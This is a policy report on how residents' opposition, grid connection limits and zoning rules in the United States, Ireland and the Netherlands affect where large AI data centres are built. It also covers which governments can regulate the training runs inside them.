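# How local opposition to data centres affects where frontier AI compute is built and who can regulate it

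## Who decides where a data centre is built, and who can regulate what runs in it

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses computer servers and the equipment that stores their data, connects them and keeps them cool. Most online services run in data centres. The largest new ones serve artificial intelligence, and they use so much electricity and land that residents, local councils, energy regulators and grid operators have delayed or refused projects in Ireland, the Netherlands, Singapore and much of the United States. Other governments want to host them. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, lists cheap energy, permissive siting rules and sovereign wealth among the attractions of the Gulf states. A government's power to inspect or halt the work done in a data centre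 depends partly on where the data centre is.

### What makes a training site different

Frontier compute means the largest concentrations of AI chips, which companies use to train and run the most capable models. In training, a model learns from a massive body of data, and the computation that produces one model is called a training run. Using the finished model to answer queries is called inference. A frontier training run can take months of continuous operation, with the machines drawing an average of 70 to 80 per cent of their rated maximum power, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026).

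AI data centres differ from ordinary cloud data centres most obviously in size. The International Energy Agency's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* puts a conventional site at around 10 to 25 megawatts and a large AI-focused one at 100 megawatts or more. The largest now far exceed that. The research group Epoch AI estimates the capacity of AI sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest. Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic share the site, and its computing hardware alone can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while San Diego uses about 800 on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

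Computing capacity has grown faster than power, because newer chips do more work per watt. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months over the same period.

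The word "hyperscale" is common in planning disputes but has no single definition. In industry usage, it can mean a data centre with as few as 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet. Laws that restrict hyperscale data centres set their own thresholds, by area or by megawatts, so a building may count as hyperscale in one place and not in another.

A training site is also hard for the grid to supply. Its demand looks flat from hour to hour, but Newkirk and colleagues describe swings of thousands of watts per server within milliseconds, happening in all the servers in a run at the same time. An engineer deciding whether to connect the site has to consider the stability of the local supply as well as the amount of power.

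Distance from users hardly matters to a training run, since nobody is waiting for an answer, and it matters less to inference than people often assume. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of a signal travelling 10,000 kilometres from Texas to Tokyo. Through fibre, at about 200,000 kilometres a second, the trip takes about 50 milliseconds. A model that writes 100 words a second needs ten seconds for a thousand-word answer, so the distance adds about half of one per cent to the wait. Driverless cars and AI-driven video games may need faster responses, and nearby sites can save bandwidth, but for much ordinary use the legal reasons to build near customers seem to matter as much as the physical ones. Some customers want their data to stay in a given country, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, describes controls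 from Google and OpenAI that tie processing or data to a chosen region.

AI compute is concentrated in fewer sites than cloud computing. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) cites an industry count of more than 4,200 data centres in the United States, and cloud companies spread their work over many of them. Epoch AI estimates that 86 sites hold 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. A frontier training run has usually occupied one site. Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years ahead would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents and that Fairwater would have twice as many, so companies could keep training at one site. They may not, because splitting a run lets a company use spare power wherever it finds some, though it also adds points of failure. If splitting becomes routine, the refusal of any one very large site will matter less.

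### The approvals a project needs

No single authority in the United States approves a data centre. The Congressional Research Service found no federal requirement that applies to every project, and states and localities make most siting decisions. Other countries give similar powers to different bodies, but a developer generally has to secure land, environmental permits, electricity and chips. Developers often pursue several of these at once, in no strict order.

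**Land and zoning.** Cities and counties usually control zoning. States such as Virginia, Texas and Illinois generally leave it to municipalities, according to a legal guide on Mondaq, and much depends on whether the local code classifies a data centre as a permitted use or a special use. A permitted use allows by-right development, which means the developer can build without a council vote. A special use needs specific approval, which gives residents a hearing to attend and officials to lobby. Objectors can also press for a moratorium, a temporary halt on approving or connecting new data centres. If they lose, they can go to court. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes suits alleging that local governments broke their own permitting procedures. Some states have responded by requiring municipalities to decide faster and limiting the grounds for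 refusal.

State and local agencies issue many environmental permits under powers that federal law delegates to them. Air permits matter most for a site with its own turbines or large banks of diesel generators. The strictest rules apply when a site's potential emissions pass a threshold, even if its actual emissions stay lower. A developer can avoid these rules by accepting an enforceable emissions cap, which makes the site a "synthetic minor source" (Gibson Dunn, *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers*).

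A developer that caps its emissions to qualify for a minor air permit may also face less public comment in some places. States differ in how they tell the public about minor permits, S&P Global reported, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has proposed letting them decide whether and when to consult at all. The EPA has also proposed letting construction start before an air permit is issued. Patrick Drupp of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, objected in Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* that the rush would override protections for health. Starting early would probably also weaken objectors' bargaining position, since a half-finished building is harder to refuse than a planned one. They could still sue. The law firm Clark Hill notes at least one citizen suit under the Clean Air Act against an operator that had treated its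 turbines as "temporary" and therefore exempt.

**Electricity.** A developer can buy power from the local utility, sign a contract with a particular power plant, or generate its own. Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026), in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, point out that power bought under such a contract normally still travels over the grid, so the developer still has to wait for a connection. Only behind-the-meter power, which a plant at the site delivers directly, avoids that wait.

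State and federal regulators share authority over grid connections, and the division is disputed. Utilities answer to state regulators. Regional grid operators run the high-voltage network in much of the country under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), though FERC's authority does not extend to most of Texas. Connecting large customers had always been a state matter until June 2026, when FERC ordered six grid operators to justify their rules for such connections, as the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* reported. PJM, the largest operator, covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. It proposed cutting supply in some circumstances to large customers that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, partly because it intruded on state jurisdiction,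 according to Howland (2026) in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. By mid-November PJM had instead proposed studying new power plants and new large customers together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

So many people are fighting over these rules because the waits for power are long. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers can typically finish a very large data centre in one to two years, while a new transmission line takes four to eight. Time to power, the time from a project's approval to its first running chips, therefore often depends on the grid. Generating power on site only partly avoids this problem, and it means the developer has to deal with the air regulator. Newkirk and colleagues cite waiting lists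 of four to seven years for gas turbines, and Lawson and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 2.2 per cent of announced behind-the-meter capacity was running by mid-2026.

Residents have no vote on whether a data centre is connected to the grid. They can argue before the state regulator about who should pay for the upgrades, and they can contest the separate permits that any new power line or power plant needs.

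**Chips and export licences.** For many data centres abroad, a seller of advanced American chips needs an export licence, which is government permission to send controlled goods to a foreign buyer. Sites in the United States need no export licence for their chips, although supply problems can still delay them. The US Commerce Department decides on licences without a public hearing, and people living beside the proposed site have no formal part in the decision. Any influence they have is through their own government or Congress.

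### Residents' opposition and a grid operator's refusal

The phrase "local opposition" covers two quite different obstacles to data centres, though news reports often use it to explain every stalled project. One obstacle is residents who object to a particular building in a particular place, over noise, water, land or electricity bills, and who work through elected officials and judges. A developer may win them over with money or a better design, or build in a county with less opposition.

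Grid operators usually cite a lack of capacity when they refuse an electricity supply. A connection limit is any rule or decision by which a grid operator or energy regulator refuses, delays or sets conditions on a supply. It can apply to every large customer on the affected part of the network, including those whom the neighbours would welcome, because local support does not add capacity. The developer has to wait, pay for new equipment, generate its own power or go elsewhere. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* also treats slow connections and community resistance as separate constraints.

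Grid shortages and local opposition feed each other. Where utilities must build new lines for data centres and spread the cost over all their customers, a shortage of grid capacity gives households a grievance, which can reach the regulator who writes the connection rules. The IEA adds that prices need not rise, since a grid with surplus supply can spread its fixed costs over more demand and lower them. Where a project faces both problems, a rough test is whether the site would get its power if every resident dropped their objection. If it would not, even strong opposition may not have been decisive.

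### Four ways a government can reach a training run

A zoning board can keep a data centre out of a county, but it has no say over which models developers train inside once it is built. National governments hold most of that power, though in the United States the states hold some of it. *Beyond Training*, following Hawkins and colleagues, divides control over compute into three kinds, based on where the computers are, the nationality of the provider and the nationality of the chip vendor. Governments can also exert control through access to their markets.

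A state has territorial jurisdiction over a data centre on its soil, which means it has legal authority over what happens there. If an American company trained a model in a data centre outside Dublin, an Irish court could order the operators to hand over records. This is the most physical of the four, because the host state can send inspectors or have the power cut. A gigawatt site is also hard to hide, because its cooling equipment shows up in satellite images.

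Nationality jurisdiction is a state's authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. For example, the US government could demand records from an American cloud company about a site it runs in Norway. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) notes that both the United States and China have laws compelling their companies to comply with such requests wherever the data is stored. The order could go to the developer or to the operator, the company that runs the data centre or sells its computing, and these are often different firms. At Colossus 2 in Memphis, SpaceXAI owns the chips, while Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor among the users. A legal claim is weaker than control because, as Richardson and colleagues stress, its result depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements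 between states, and several governments may claim jurisdiction over the same site.

Control over chip supply takes effect earliest. If the United States refused a licence for Nvidia chips bound for a new campus overseas, the owner could have land, permits and electricity and still be unable to train a frontier model there. Substitutes exist, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Control over supply weakens once the chips are delivered. Richardson and colleagues therefore regard operators as a useful complement to export controls, because operators can still restrict the use of chips already in place.

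A government can regulate AI developers by setting conditions on access to its market. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that California's AI laws apply according to where the user is, so a company in Tokyo that serves Californians must comply. Some laws impose duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold, wherever the training took place. But this approach depends on the developer wanting to sell in that market, and a company that keeps a model for internal use has no customers there to lose.

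Moving a project changes only some of these routes. If a company loses a vote in one county and builds in the next, federal authority over the project stays the same. Crossing a state line puts the site under a different legislature and air agency. A developer can also move only part of a project across a state line. The gas turbines for Colossus 2 are just over the border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests this may be because approval there was faster. If the whole site moves abroad, the host country gains territorial jurisdiction, and the home government keeps whatever powers it can enforce through the companies and the chips.

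Moving projects abroad looks feasible on paper. In a global model by Qu and colleagues, placing new capacity where energy is plentiful could allow over 95 per cent of the data centres now facing grid delays to be running in 2030. The model, which is based on energy, water, fibre, land and financing risk, favours sites in Canada, the Arabian Peninsula and the Nordic countries. It estimates what developers could do, which may differ considerably from what they have done. Each case has to be examined to establish whether a local refusal stops a project, moves it within the country or moves it abroad, and whether legal authority over the computers moves with it.

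## Ireland: limits on connecting to the electricity grid

Data centres used 23 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5 per cent in 2015, according to the CSO, the national statistics office. Households used 28 per cent. Data centre consumption rose from 1,240 to 7,663 gigawatt-hours a year over the decade, accounting for about three quarters of the growth in the country's demand. Ireland's data centres together drew an average of about 875 megawatts in 2025, which is less than the computing hardware at New Carlisle, one of the largest American sites, can draw.

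Nearly all of these data centres are around Dublin. *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026), by EirGrid, the state-owned company that runs the high-voltage grid, attributes this to power lines built in the 1970s and 1980s, which gave the area spare capacity. Data centres have since used most of it. Peak demand on the whole island is only about 7.5 gigawatts, and the island has no alternating-current link to the European grid, so a sudden change in demand at a few large sites can disturb the whole system.

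### The direction of November 2021

By 2021 EirGrid was receiving applications faster than it could plan for them. The national broadcaster RTÉ reported that they totalled about 1,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equivalent to megawatts) within a year. The energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), warned that doing nothing would lead to rolling blackouts. It had said in June that it did not consider a moratorium appropriate, according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

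On 23 November 2021 the regulator issued a direction, CRU/21/124, to EirGrid and to ESB Networks, which runs the local distribution lines. A ministerial answer in the Oireachtas (2024), the Irish parliament, lists the four criteria that the two grid operators had to consider for each application:

- whether the site was in a constrained part of the grid, meaning one short of capacity;
- whether the applicant could bring generation or storage at least equal to its demand, available on request ("dispatchable");
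- whether it could reduce its draw from the grid when asked, by switching to that equipment;
- whether it could reduce its consumption when asked.

The direction left the grid operators to weigh the four criteria, none of which is a ban, and EirGrid treated location as decisive. Just before Christmas it began telling developers that new sites in the Dublin area would get no connection until at least 2028. Developers had expected that generating power on site would secure them a connection, according to RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*. After a call with EirGrid, the head of IDA Ireland, the state agency that recruits foreign investors, believed that it would still consider Dublin applications case by case, but EirGrid restated its refusal a few weeks later.

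In the 2024 answer, the minister still maintained that the direction "did not constitute a moratorium". That was true of the text, and of parts of the country with spare grid capacity. But 65 of Ireland's 70 data centres were in the Dublin area when the halt began, so refusing connections there closed most of the market to new data centres.

The halt did not affect developers who already had connection agreements, so consumption kept rising. CSO figures show that data centres used 91 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2021, while all other customers' use grew by about 3 per cent. EirGrid now has about 2 gigawatts of data centres under contract, and many have not yet drawn their full allowance.

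The halt was the grid operator's decision, and residents had no part in it.

### Projects that stalled, and the turn to gas

The grid halt led to data centres "being paused, canceled, or their owners going bankrupt", according to Data Center Dynamics' *21 Irish data centers planned outside Greater Dublin after city ban*. In November 2025 an industry representative told AFP (carried by SpaceDaily) that another €5.8 billion of planned investment was "potentially marooned" for lack of electricity.

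Objectors have also stopped or stalled projects through appeals and legal challenges. Apple planned an €850 million data centre at Athenry, in the west of Ireland, in 2015 and abandoned it after delays and legal challenges in 2018, three years before the regulator's direction, according to Simmons & Simmons' *What's the future for Ireland's data centres?* More recently, up to ten third-party appeals stalled a €1 billion campus and solar farm on 600 acres in Westmeath, according to The Irish Times' *Plans for €1bn Westmeath data centre stalled* (2026). Such appeals go to the national planning body, which has no role in allocating grid capacity.

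Some developers tried to get around the shortage by generating their own electricity from gas. By November 2023, eleven data centres had contracts to connect to the gas network, with a combined maximum load of 2,100 megawatts, according to figures given to the Oireachtas (2023). Another nineteen had made formal enquiries, for 40 to 1,300 megawatts each. These figures measure gas demand, and a generator turns only part of the energy in gas into electricity. Most of the sites probably had a grid connection too. Government policy is against "islanded" data centres, which have no grid connection and run mainly on their own fossil-fuel plants.

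### The decision of December 2025

After four years and several consultations, the regulator published a new policy, CRU/2025236, on 12 December 2025. It applies only to data centre applications made after that date. Earlier applications continue under the 2021 direction.

The main rule requires a data centre that wants a grid connection of 10 MVA or more to provide dispatchable generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the most power it may take from the grid. Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) explains that "nearby" means electrically close, ideally at the same point on the network, and that several data centres may be able to share a plant. The plant needs its own grid connection and must sell into the wholesale market. The regulator discounts the plant's capacity to allow for breakdowns and other limits, so a 100-megawatt data centre would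 need a gas plant somewhat larger than 100 megawatts. The data centre cannot ramp up to full demand until the plant is running.

Sites from 1 to 10 MVA can meet the requirement with behind-the-meter generation. Sites below 1 MVA are exempt, although a grid operator can still refuse them because of their location.

Every site of 1 MVA or more must also match at least 80 per cent of its annual demand with additional renewable electricity generated in the Republic. A 100-megawatt data centre running constantly uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, so its owner would have to support new wind or solar farms producing about 700 gigawatt-hours. According to the CRU, projects that have had contracts under the state's renewable support schemes do not count. The owner has six years to comply from the day the site is first connected.

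The grid operators must now assess each site individually instead of judging a whole region, and they must regularly publish where capacity exists. They can still refuse a connection, and if a data centre's generation later proves unreliable, they can cut the amount of power it may draw.

### Objections to the new policy

Environmental groups object mainly to the renewable rule. Renewable supply can match a data centre's demand over a year without matching it every hour. A wind farm may produce a surplus in a storm and almost nothing on a still evening, when a gas plant has to make up the difference. In Friends of the Earth's *CRU decision risks putting Ireland back in climate laggard territory* (2025), the group's campaigns director, Jerry Mac Evilly, called the rule "merely an accounting exercise" and argued that the six-year allowance would mean years of gas-fired power. He also wanted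 new renewables to go to housing and transport before data centres.

During the consultation, some respondents argued that Ireland's climate law obliged the regulator to apply emissions ceilings to connections. The regulator replied that the climate law gave it no new functions and that it could not lawfully cap emissions through connection policy, according to the law firm Philip Lee's *Re-balancing the digital bargain*. The regulator instead based the 80 per cent rule on its duty under electricity law to take account of renewable energy policy. The rule was a concession, since the draft had only required data centres to report their renewable use and emissions. It did not satisfy Friends of the Earth, which rejects the regulator's reading of the climate law.

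Industry complained that the treatment of constrained areas would in effect continue the Dublin moratorium. The regulator kept location as a criterion but promised to assess each site individually and provide better information. RTÉ reported that the business lobby was fairly content at first and that the American Chamber of Commerce Ireland welcomed the clarity. Cost may be a harder problem. Philip Lee points out that the new plants can win only one-year contracts in the market that pays generators to be available, so the plants are hard to finance unless the data centre pays.

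### What the grid could accept in 2026

News coverage was premature in treating the decision as the end of the Dublin ban. A typical headline was Energy Connects' *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers*. EirGrid's assessment, published in May 2026, classed greater Dublin as "fully constrained", citing the generation that the new policy requires.

When a power line develops a fault, nearby generators feed a surge of current into it, which circuit breakers must interrupt. In Dublin, the potential surge is already near or above the equipment's safe limit, and each new generator would add to it. EirGrid therefore cannot accept more generators on the city's 110- and 220-kilovolt networks until it has built more 400-kilovolt lines. This affects large data centres because each must bring a power plant, and there is currently nowhere in Dublin to connect one.

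Elsewhere, EirGrid sees room for perhaps 50 to 100 megawatts in each of the Galway, Limerick and Cork areas, and advises developers to assume that connections there will start only in the mid-2030s. A survey it ran at the regulator's request found interest in another 6 gigawatts, which would double the system's peak demand, but these were expressions of interest and not applications. Hannah Daly, an energy researcher at University College Cork, made the same point about a similar figure, 5.8 gigawatts by 2040, in evidence reported in The Irish Times' *Data centre electricity demand could exceed power usage of entire country* (2026). She still thought the scale was significant enough for parliament to consider carefully.

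The new application process opened on 20 May 2026 and is slow by design. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New data centre connection rules* (2026), a developer needs a valid planning application for the data centre before EirGrid will hold even a preliminary meeting, and full planning permission for the power plant before formally applying. The policy was also under judicial review in June. Any data centre that connected in 2026 almost certainly did so under an older contract or application.

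Those older contracts are enough to keep demand growing. The regulator's decision cites an EirGrid forecast that data centres will use 31 per cent of Irish electricity by 2034. That forecast may be too high, since it had them using 9.4 terawatt-hours in 2025, well above the 7.7 that the CSO measured. *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that by October 2026 industry was again complaining that connection delays deterred developers, and quotes a lobbyist who said that the "stroke of a pen" could solve the problem. A policy decision could change the generation rule, but the 400-kilovolt lines would still have to be built.

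The government has responded by trying to move growth away from Dublin. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Cabinet approved a plan in January to develop data centres in regional "green energy parks". EirGrid expects grid connections for offshore wind on the south coast to create some capacity for them.

### Frontier training and where the capacity went

No reporting links any of the affected projects to frontier training, and the size of the Irish grid makes such a link unlikely. A data centre the size of Microsoft's Fairwater site, as planned for 2028, would need power equal to about 30 per cent of the island's peak demand. EirGrid also warns that the oscillating demand of AI data centres could threaten the system's stability. It already has trouble with data centres that abruptly cut their demand when the voltage fluctuates.

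The locations of the alternative sites also suggest that they were meant for ordinary cloud computing. Data Center Dynamics described 21 projects planned outside the restricted area, most only about 80 kilometres from Dublin, in counties such as Louth, Meath and Kildare. Cloud companies have reason to stay close to Dublin because they constantly copy data between neighbouring buildings. The developer of a standalone AI training site would have had little reason to build near Dublin, or in Ireland at all. EirGrid now expects the areas around greater Dublin to be constrained for large data centres as well.

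Some investment has probably gone abroad, although the evidence comes mostly from people with an interest in saying so. The lobby group Digital Infrastructure Ireland claimed in The Irish Times' *Data centre restrictions driving investment to other countries says industry group* (2024) that uncertainty was already driving investment to other European markets. *Microsoft shifting data center focus away from Ireland* (2025), a trade report reposted by BeBeez, attributed the company's shift to a lack of power. Neither claim links a specific refusal in Ireland to a specific site abroad. Dublin is not alone in losing ground, since the five established hubs received only 37 per cent of the capacity added in Europe in the second quarter of 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). If an American company builds in Spain instead of Ireland, Spain has territorial jurisdiction over the site, but EU law applies in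 both countries.

### Authority that follows a company's headquarters

Ireland also has a kind of authority over technology companies that does not depend on where their data centres are. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the data protection regulator of the country where it has its main establishment, usually its European headquarters. Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X all have theirs in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads supervision of how they handle personal data throughout the EU.

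The commission used this power over AI training in August 2024, when it went to the High Court in Dublin over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train the AI model Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected over the previous three months. The case depended on the data and on X's Irish subsidiary, so it would have been the same wherever the chips were located.

The power to regulate how a company uses personal data can pass from one country to another even if the company's computers stay where they are. In 2023, when OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, Italy's data protection regulator temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. OpenAI later made Dublin its European base, and in December 2024 the Italian regulator passed its file on the company to the Irish regulator.

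Ireland could therefore keep this role even if it refused every new data centre. It could also lose the role while its data centres stayed, because a company can move its headquarters by reorganising its subsidiaries. The power covers only personal data, and the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the main role in supervising the dangers of models. Ireland also shares the power with the other European regulators, who can overrule it through their joint board. In 2023 they overruled the Irish regulator's decision not to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and it had to fine the company €1.2 billion.

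## Amsterdam and the Dutch limits on very large data centres

Data centres used 4.6 per cent of Dutch electricity in 2024 (Darroch, 2026, *Campaigners call for Amsterdam to pull plug on giant data centre*). That is far below the Irish share, but about 71 per cent of Dutch data centre floor space is in the Amsterdam region. In Dublin the grid operator closed the market to new sites, whereas elected councils around Amsterdam used zoning law to limit them four years before the high-voltage grid filled up.

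### The 2019 halt and the cap that replaced it

On 11 July 2019 the council of Haarlemmermeer, the municipality around Schiphol airport, halted data centre development for a year. Amsterdam followed the next day. Both councils used a preparatory decision (*voorbereidingsbesluit*), which freezes the existing situation while a council writes a new zoning plan. According to Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019), the purpose was to put data centres "on hold" until a policy was ready.

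The councils needed a freeze because data centres had until then been allowed, in effect, by right. *Increasing control of data centre locations*, a guide by the law firm Stibbe, explains that a municipality could not refuse a permit for a data centre in a business zone if the design met the building rules. To be able to refuse, it first had to write separate zoning for data centres, as it might for supermarkets within a retail zone. Amsterdam's alderman for spatial development, Marieke van Doorninck, complained of having "hardly any instruments" to control their location, Global Construction Review reported. Liander, which runs the local distribution grid, had forecast that data centres could take up to 37 per cent of the city's energy by 2030.

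The freeze did not apply to existing projects, according to the Dutch Data Center Association's *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* (2019). Every later Dutch limit has included a similar exception.

In December 2020 Amsterdam replaced the freeze with a cap. Data centres could add at most 670 MVA of connection capacity by 2030, or about 67 megawatts a year, and only in four areas: the port, Schinkelkwartier, Amstel III and the Science Park. This was the lowest growth option before the council, but it was still loose. By 2024 data centres in the city had contracts with Liander for about 150 megawatts in total and used about 100 at peak, according to the city's revised policy (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2026). In 2022 the province of North Holland also restricted new data centres to business parks in Amsterdam, Haarlemmermeer and Hollands Kroon, a rural municipality further north.

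### Meta's campus at Zeewolde

Meta planned a 166-hectare campus on farmland in Zeewolde, a small town in Flevoland, east of Amsterdam, with servers for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to the timeline in *Facebook will not open a data center in Zeewolde after all* (Heissen, 2022). The Dutch foreign investment agency had found no site that met the company's criteria, so Meta approached the municipality itself in late 2019, according to a government answer to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2022). Meta used a false name during the preparations, and the public learned of its involvement only in November 2021.

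The council adopted the necessary zoning plan on 16 December 2021. The national government still had some influence, because its property agency was due to sell land for the project. Within a week, the Senate asked the government in a motion to suspend the sale, as DutchNews.nl's *Senate throws spanner in works of Facebook's giant data centre plans* (2021) reported. The cabinet declined. In March 2022, senators voted on a second motion, calling on ministers to use their planning powers to block the campus.

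In the municipal elections that same month, Leefbaar Zeewolde, a local party that opposed the campus, doubled its seats to 10 out of 19, an outright majority that is rare in Dutch politics. Its leader, Tom Zonneveld, attributed the win to the data centre, according to NL Times' *Facebook data center dealt a blow with Zeewolde election results* (2022). He admitted that the zoning plan would be very difficult to reverse.

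The new council never had to try, because Meta had withdrawn by the start of July 2022. The trade site Computable reported that Meta said it looked for a good match with the surroundings and that Zeewolde was not the right investment. The town's executive was surprised, according to Computable.

Meta's project is one of the clearest Dutch cases of voters stopping a specific data centre, although no authority ever refused it. The zoning plan remained in force and the cabinet was still willing to sell the land. But Meta faced years of building under a council elected to oppose the project, and the Senate was also contesting the land sale. Meta did not blame the election, so commercial reasons may also have contributed. A lack of grid capacity is a less convincing explanation, because the newspaper NRC had reported in December 2021 that the state, under pressure from the company, arranged priority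 for the project on the grid.

### The national rule on hyperscale sites

During the Zeewolde dispute, the national government took over the siting of the largest data centres. On 16 February 2022 the housing minister issued a preparatory decision that halted new hyperscale data centres for nine months everywhere in the country except two locations. He renewed it in November 2022 and August 2023, and a permanent rule took effect on 1 January 2024. In a consultation document on Internetconsultatie.nl, the government argued that the effects of such sites and their demand for energy went beyond the interests of any one municipality or province.

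The rule applies to data centres with more than 10 hectares of built floor area and a connection of 70 megawatts or more. New ones may be built only in Eemshaven, a port in the northern province of Groningen, or in Middenmeer, in Hollands Kroon. The rule did not affect Meta, even though Zeewolde was not one of the exempt locations. The interior ministry told senators that earlier applications could proceed, partly for legal certainty.

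The national rule applies only to sites that exceed both limits, so it exempts data centres with large power connections on small plots. A British developer is building three towers on the Plimsollweg in Amsterdam, all leased to Microsoft, with 99 megawatts of connection capacity on 2.2 hectares. Because the site is so small, the rule would not stop the towers even if the developer applied today. The housing minister confirmed this in written answers to two members of parliament and said that the legislature had chosen the double test deliberately (Kostić, Teunissen and Boekholt-O'Sullivan, 2026, *Vragen van de leden Kostić en Teunissen*). At the same density, about 45 megawatts per hectare, a site of roughly 450 megawatts could fit within 10 hectares and remain outside the rule.

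The minister promised to examine whether further policy was needed. In November 2026 an opposition member proposed extending the restriction to smaller data centres and combinations of them (Beckerman, 2026, *Motie van het lid Beckerman over ook kleinere datacenters*). The government plans to send parliament a letter after the Christmas recess, ahead of a debate on 21 January, about steering data centre development.

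### Amsterdam's ban and the projects it spared

Amsterdam's council froze data centre development again in November 2023. A draft policy that month would have lowered the cap to 350 MVA, but the final version allows no growth. On 12 June 2025 the council adopted a citywide zoning plan that prohibits new or expanded data centres with more than 2,000 square metres of floor space and a connection above 5 MVA. These limits are far lower than the national ones.

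The city calls its approach "no, unless". In the four designated areas, it will consider an exception only if the developer applied or opened talks before 28 December 2023, the day the city published the draft plan. Weesp, a town that merged with Amsterdam in 2022, is exempt from that deadline. The policy does not block four earlier applications, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam not allowing any more data centers in the municipality* (2025), and the city will review the policy in 2030.

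Equinix's project in Amstel III, one of those that survived the ban, has attracted more protest than the ban itself. In July 2026 the American company received a building permit for four 60-metre towers with a planned connection of 80 megawatts. By August more than 500 people had joined a campaign against the project, objecting to its demands on electricity and drinking water in a district where the city wants to build thousands of homes. The municipality replied that it would face legal action and penalties if it revoked the permit. Demonstrations that summer by Extinction Rebellion and another group, Geef Tegengas, did not stop Microsoft's project either.

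Neighbouring councils have responded differently to the pressure. Zaanstad, just north of the city, imposed its own halt in June 2025 with the same size limits as Amsterdam's. Uithoorn, to the south, is in an area with a building stop, but in July 2026 it signed an agreement with Switch Datacenters, Liander and a group of greenhouse growers as a first step towards a new data centre, according to *Switch Datacenters omzeilt bouwstop via vergroeningsplan* (van der Beek, 2026).

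### What the grid would have delayed anyway

On 18 October 2023, three weeks before Amsterdam's second freeze, the national high-voltage operator TenneT announced that North Holland's grid was full. It expects no capacity for new or larger connections for big users until about 2032. A developer seeking to build in Amsterdam in 2024 would therefore have waited years for power even with the support of local residents and councillors.

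Equinix already has its permit but will build only one of its four towers for now, using capacity on Liander's network that it requested years ago. The other three must wait for new TenneT substations, which NL Times' *Construction permit granted for massive data center in Amsterdam Zuidoost* (2026) reported should be complete in 2036. The delay is due to a limit on grid connections, not to the campaigners.

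The ban does have its own effect, mostly once grid capacity is available again. Restricting data centres lets the city avoid building three Liander substations, which would take up about 21,000 square metres that it wants for housing and other uses. Data centres would otherwise compete strongly for any new capacity. In October 2026 the broadcaster NOS reported that they accounted for a third of all the power applicants had requested, a report that was the subject of parliamentary questions answered by Aerdts (2026) in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Dassen over het NOS-bericht*. Since April 2024 the energy regulator's rules have put housing near the front of the queue and given commercial data centres no priority.

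Those rules do not apply to existing contracts. The minister told Kostić and colleagues that the Plimsollweg developer had contracted its capacity before TenneT declared the grid congested, so nobody could reassign it to homes. As in Ireland, older contracts let demand keep growing after new applicants could no longer get capacity.

In 2019, by contrast, the province's high-voltage grid could still take new customers despite local shortages, including in parts of Haarlemmermeer. The zoning freeze, rather than the grid, probably stopped most applicants. The Zeewolde project also seems to have had a way to get power.

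### Growth in the north and around Schiphol

Most of the traceable growth stayed in the Netherlands. By the third quarter of 2026, Het Hogeland, which contains Eemshaven, had more data centre capacity than any other Dutch municipality, at 405 megawatts, according to Stratix's *Niet Amsterdam, maar Het Hogeland heeft de grootste datacentercapaciteit* (2026). Capacity here means the maximum load of computing equipment the buildings can support. Haarlemmermeer followed with 382 megawatts, and Amsterdam came fourth. Het Hogeland took the lead in September, when the operator QTS opened another 45 megawatts at Eemshaven. Two more data centres are under construction there, and three are at the permit stage.

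Amsterdam's refusals do not account for all of this, because a national strategy was already directing hyperscale sites to Eemshaven and Middenmeer in March 2019, four months before the first freeze. Hollands Kroon, the municipality that includes Middenmeer, still supports that growth, according to a planning document (Gemeente Hollands Kroon, 2025). Google has a large site at Winschoten, also in the north, and is planning another in the city of Groningen. Hyperscale companies build data centres for their own use and can go where land and power are available.

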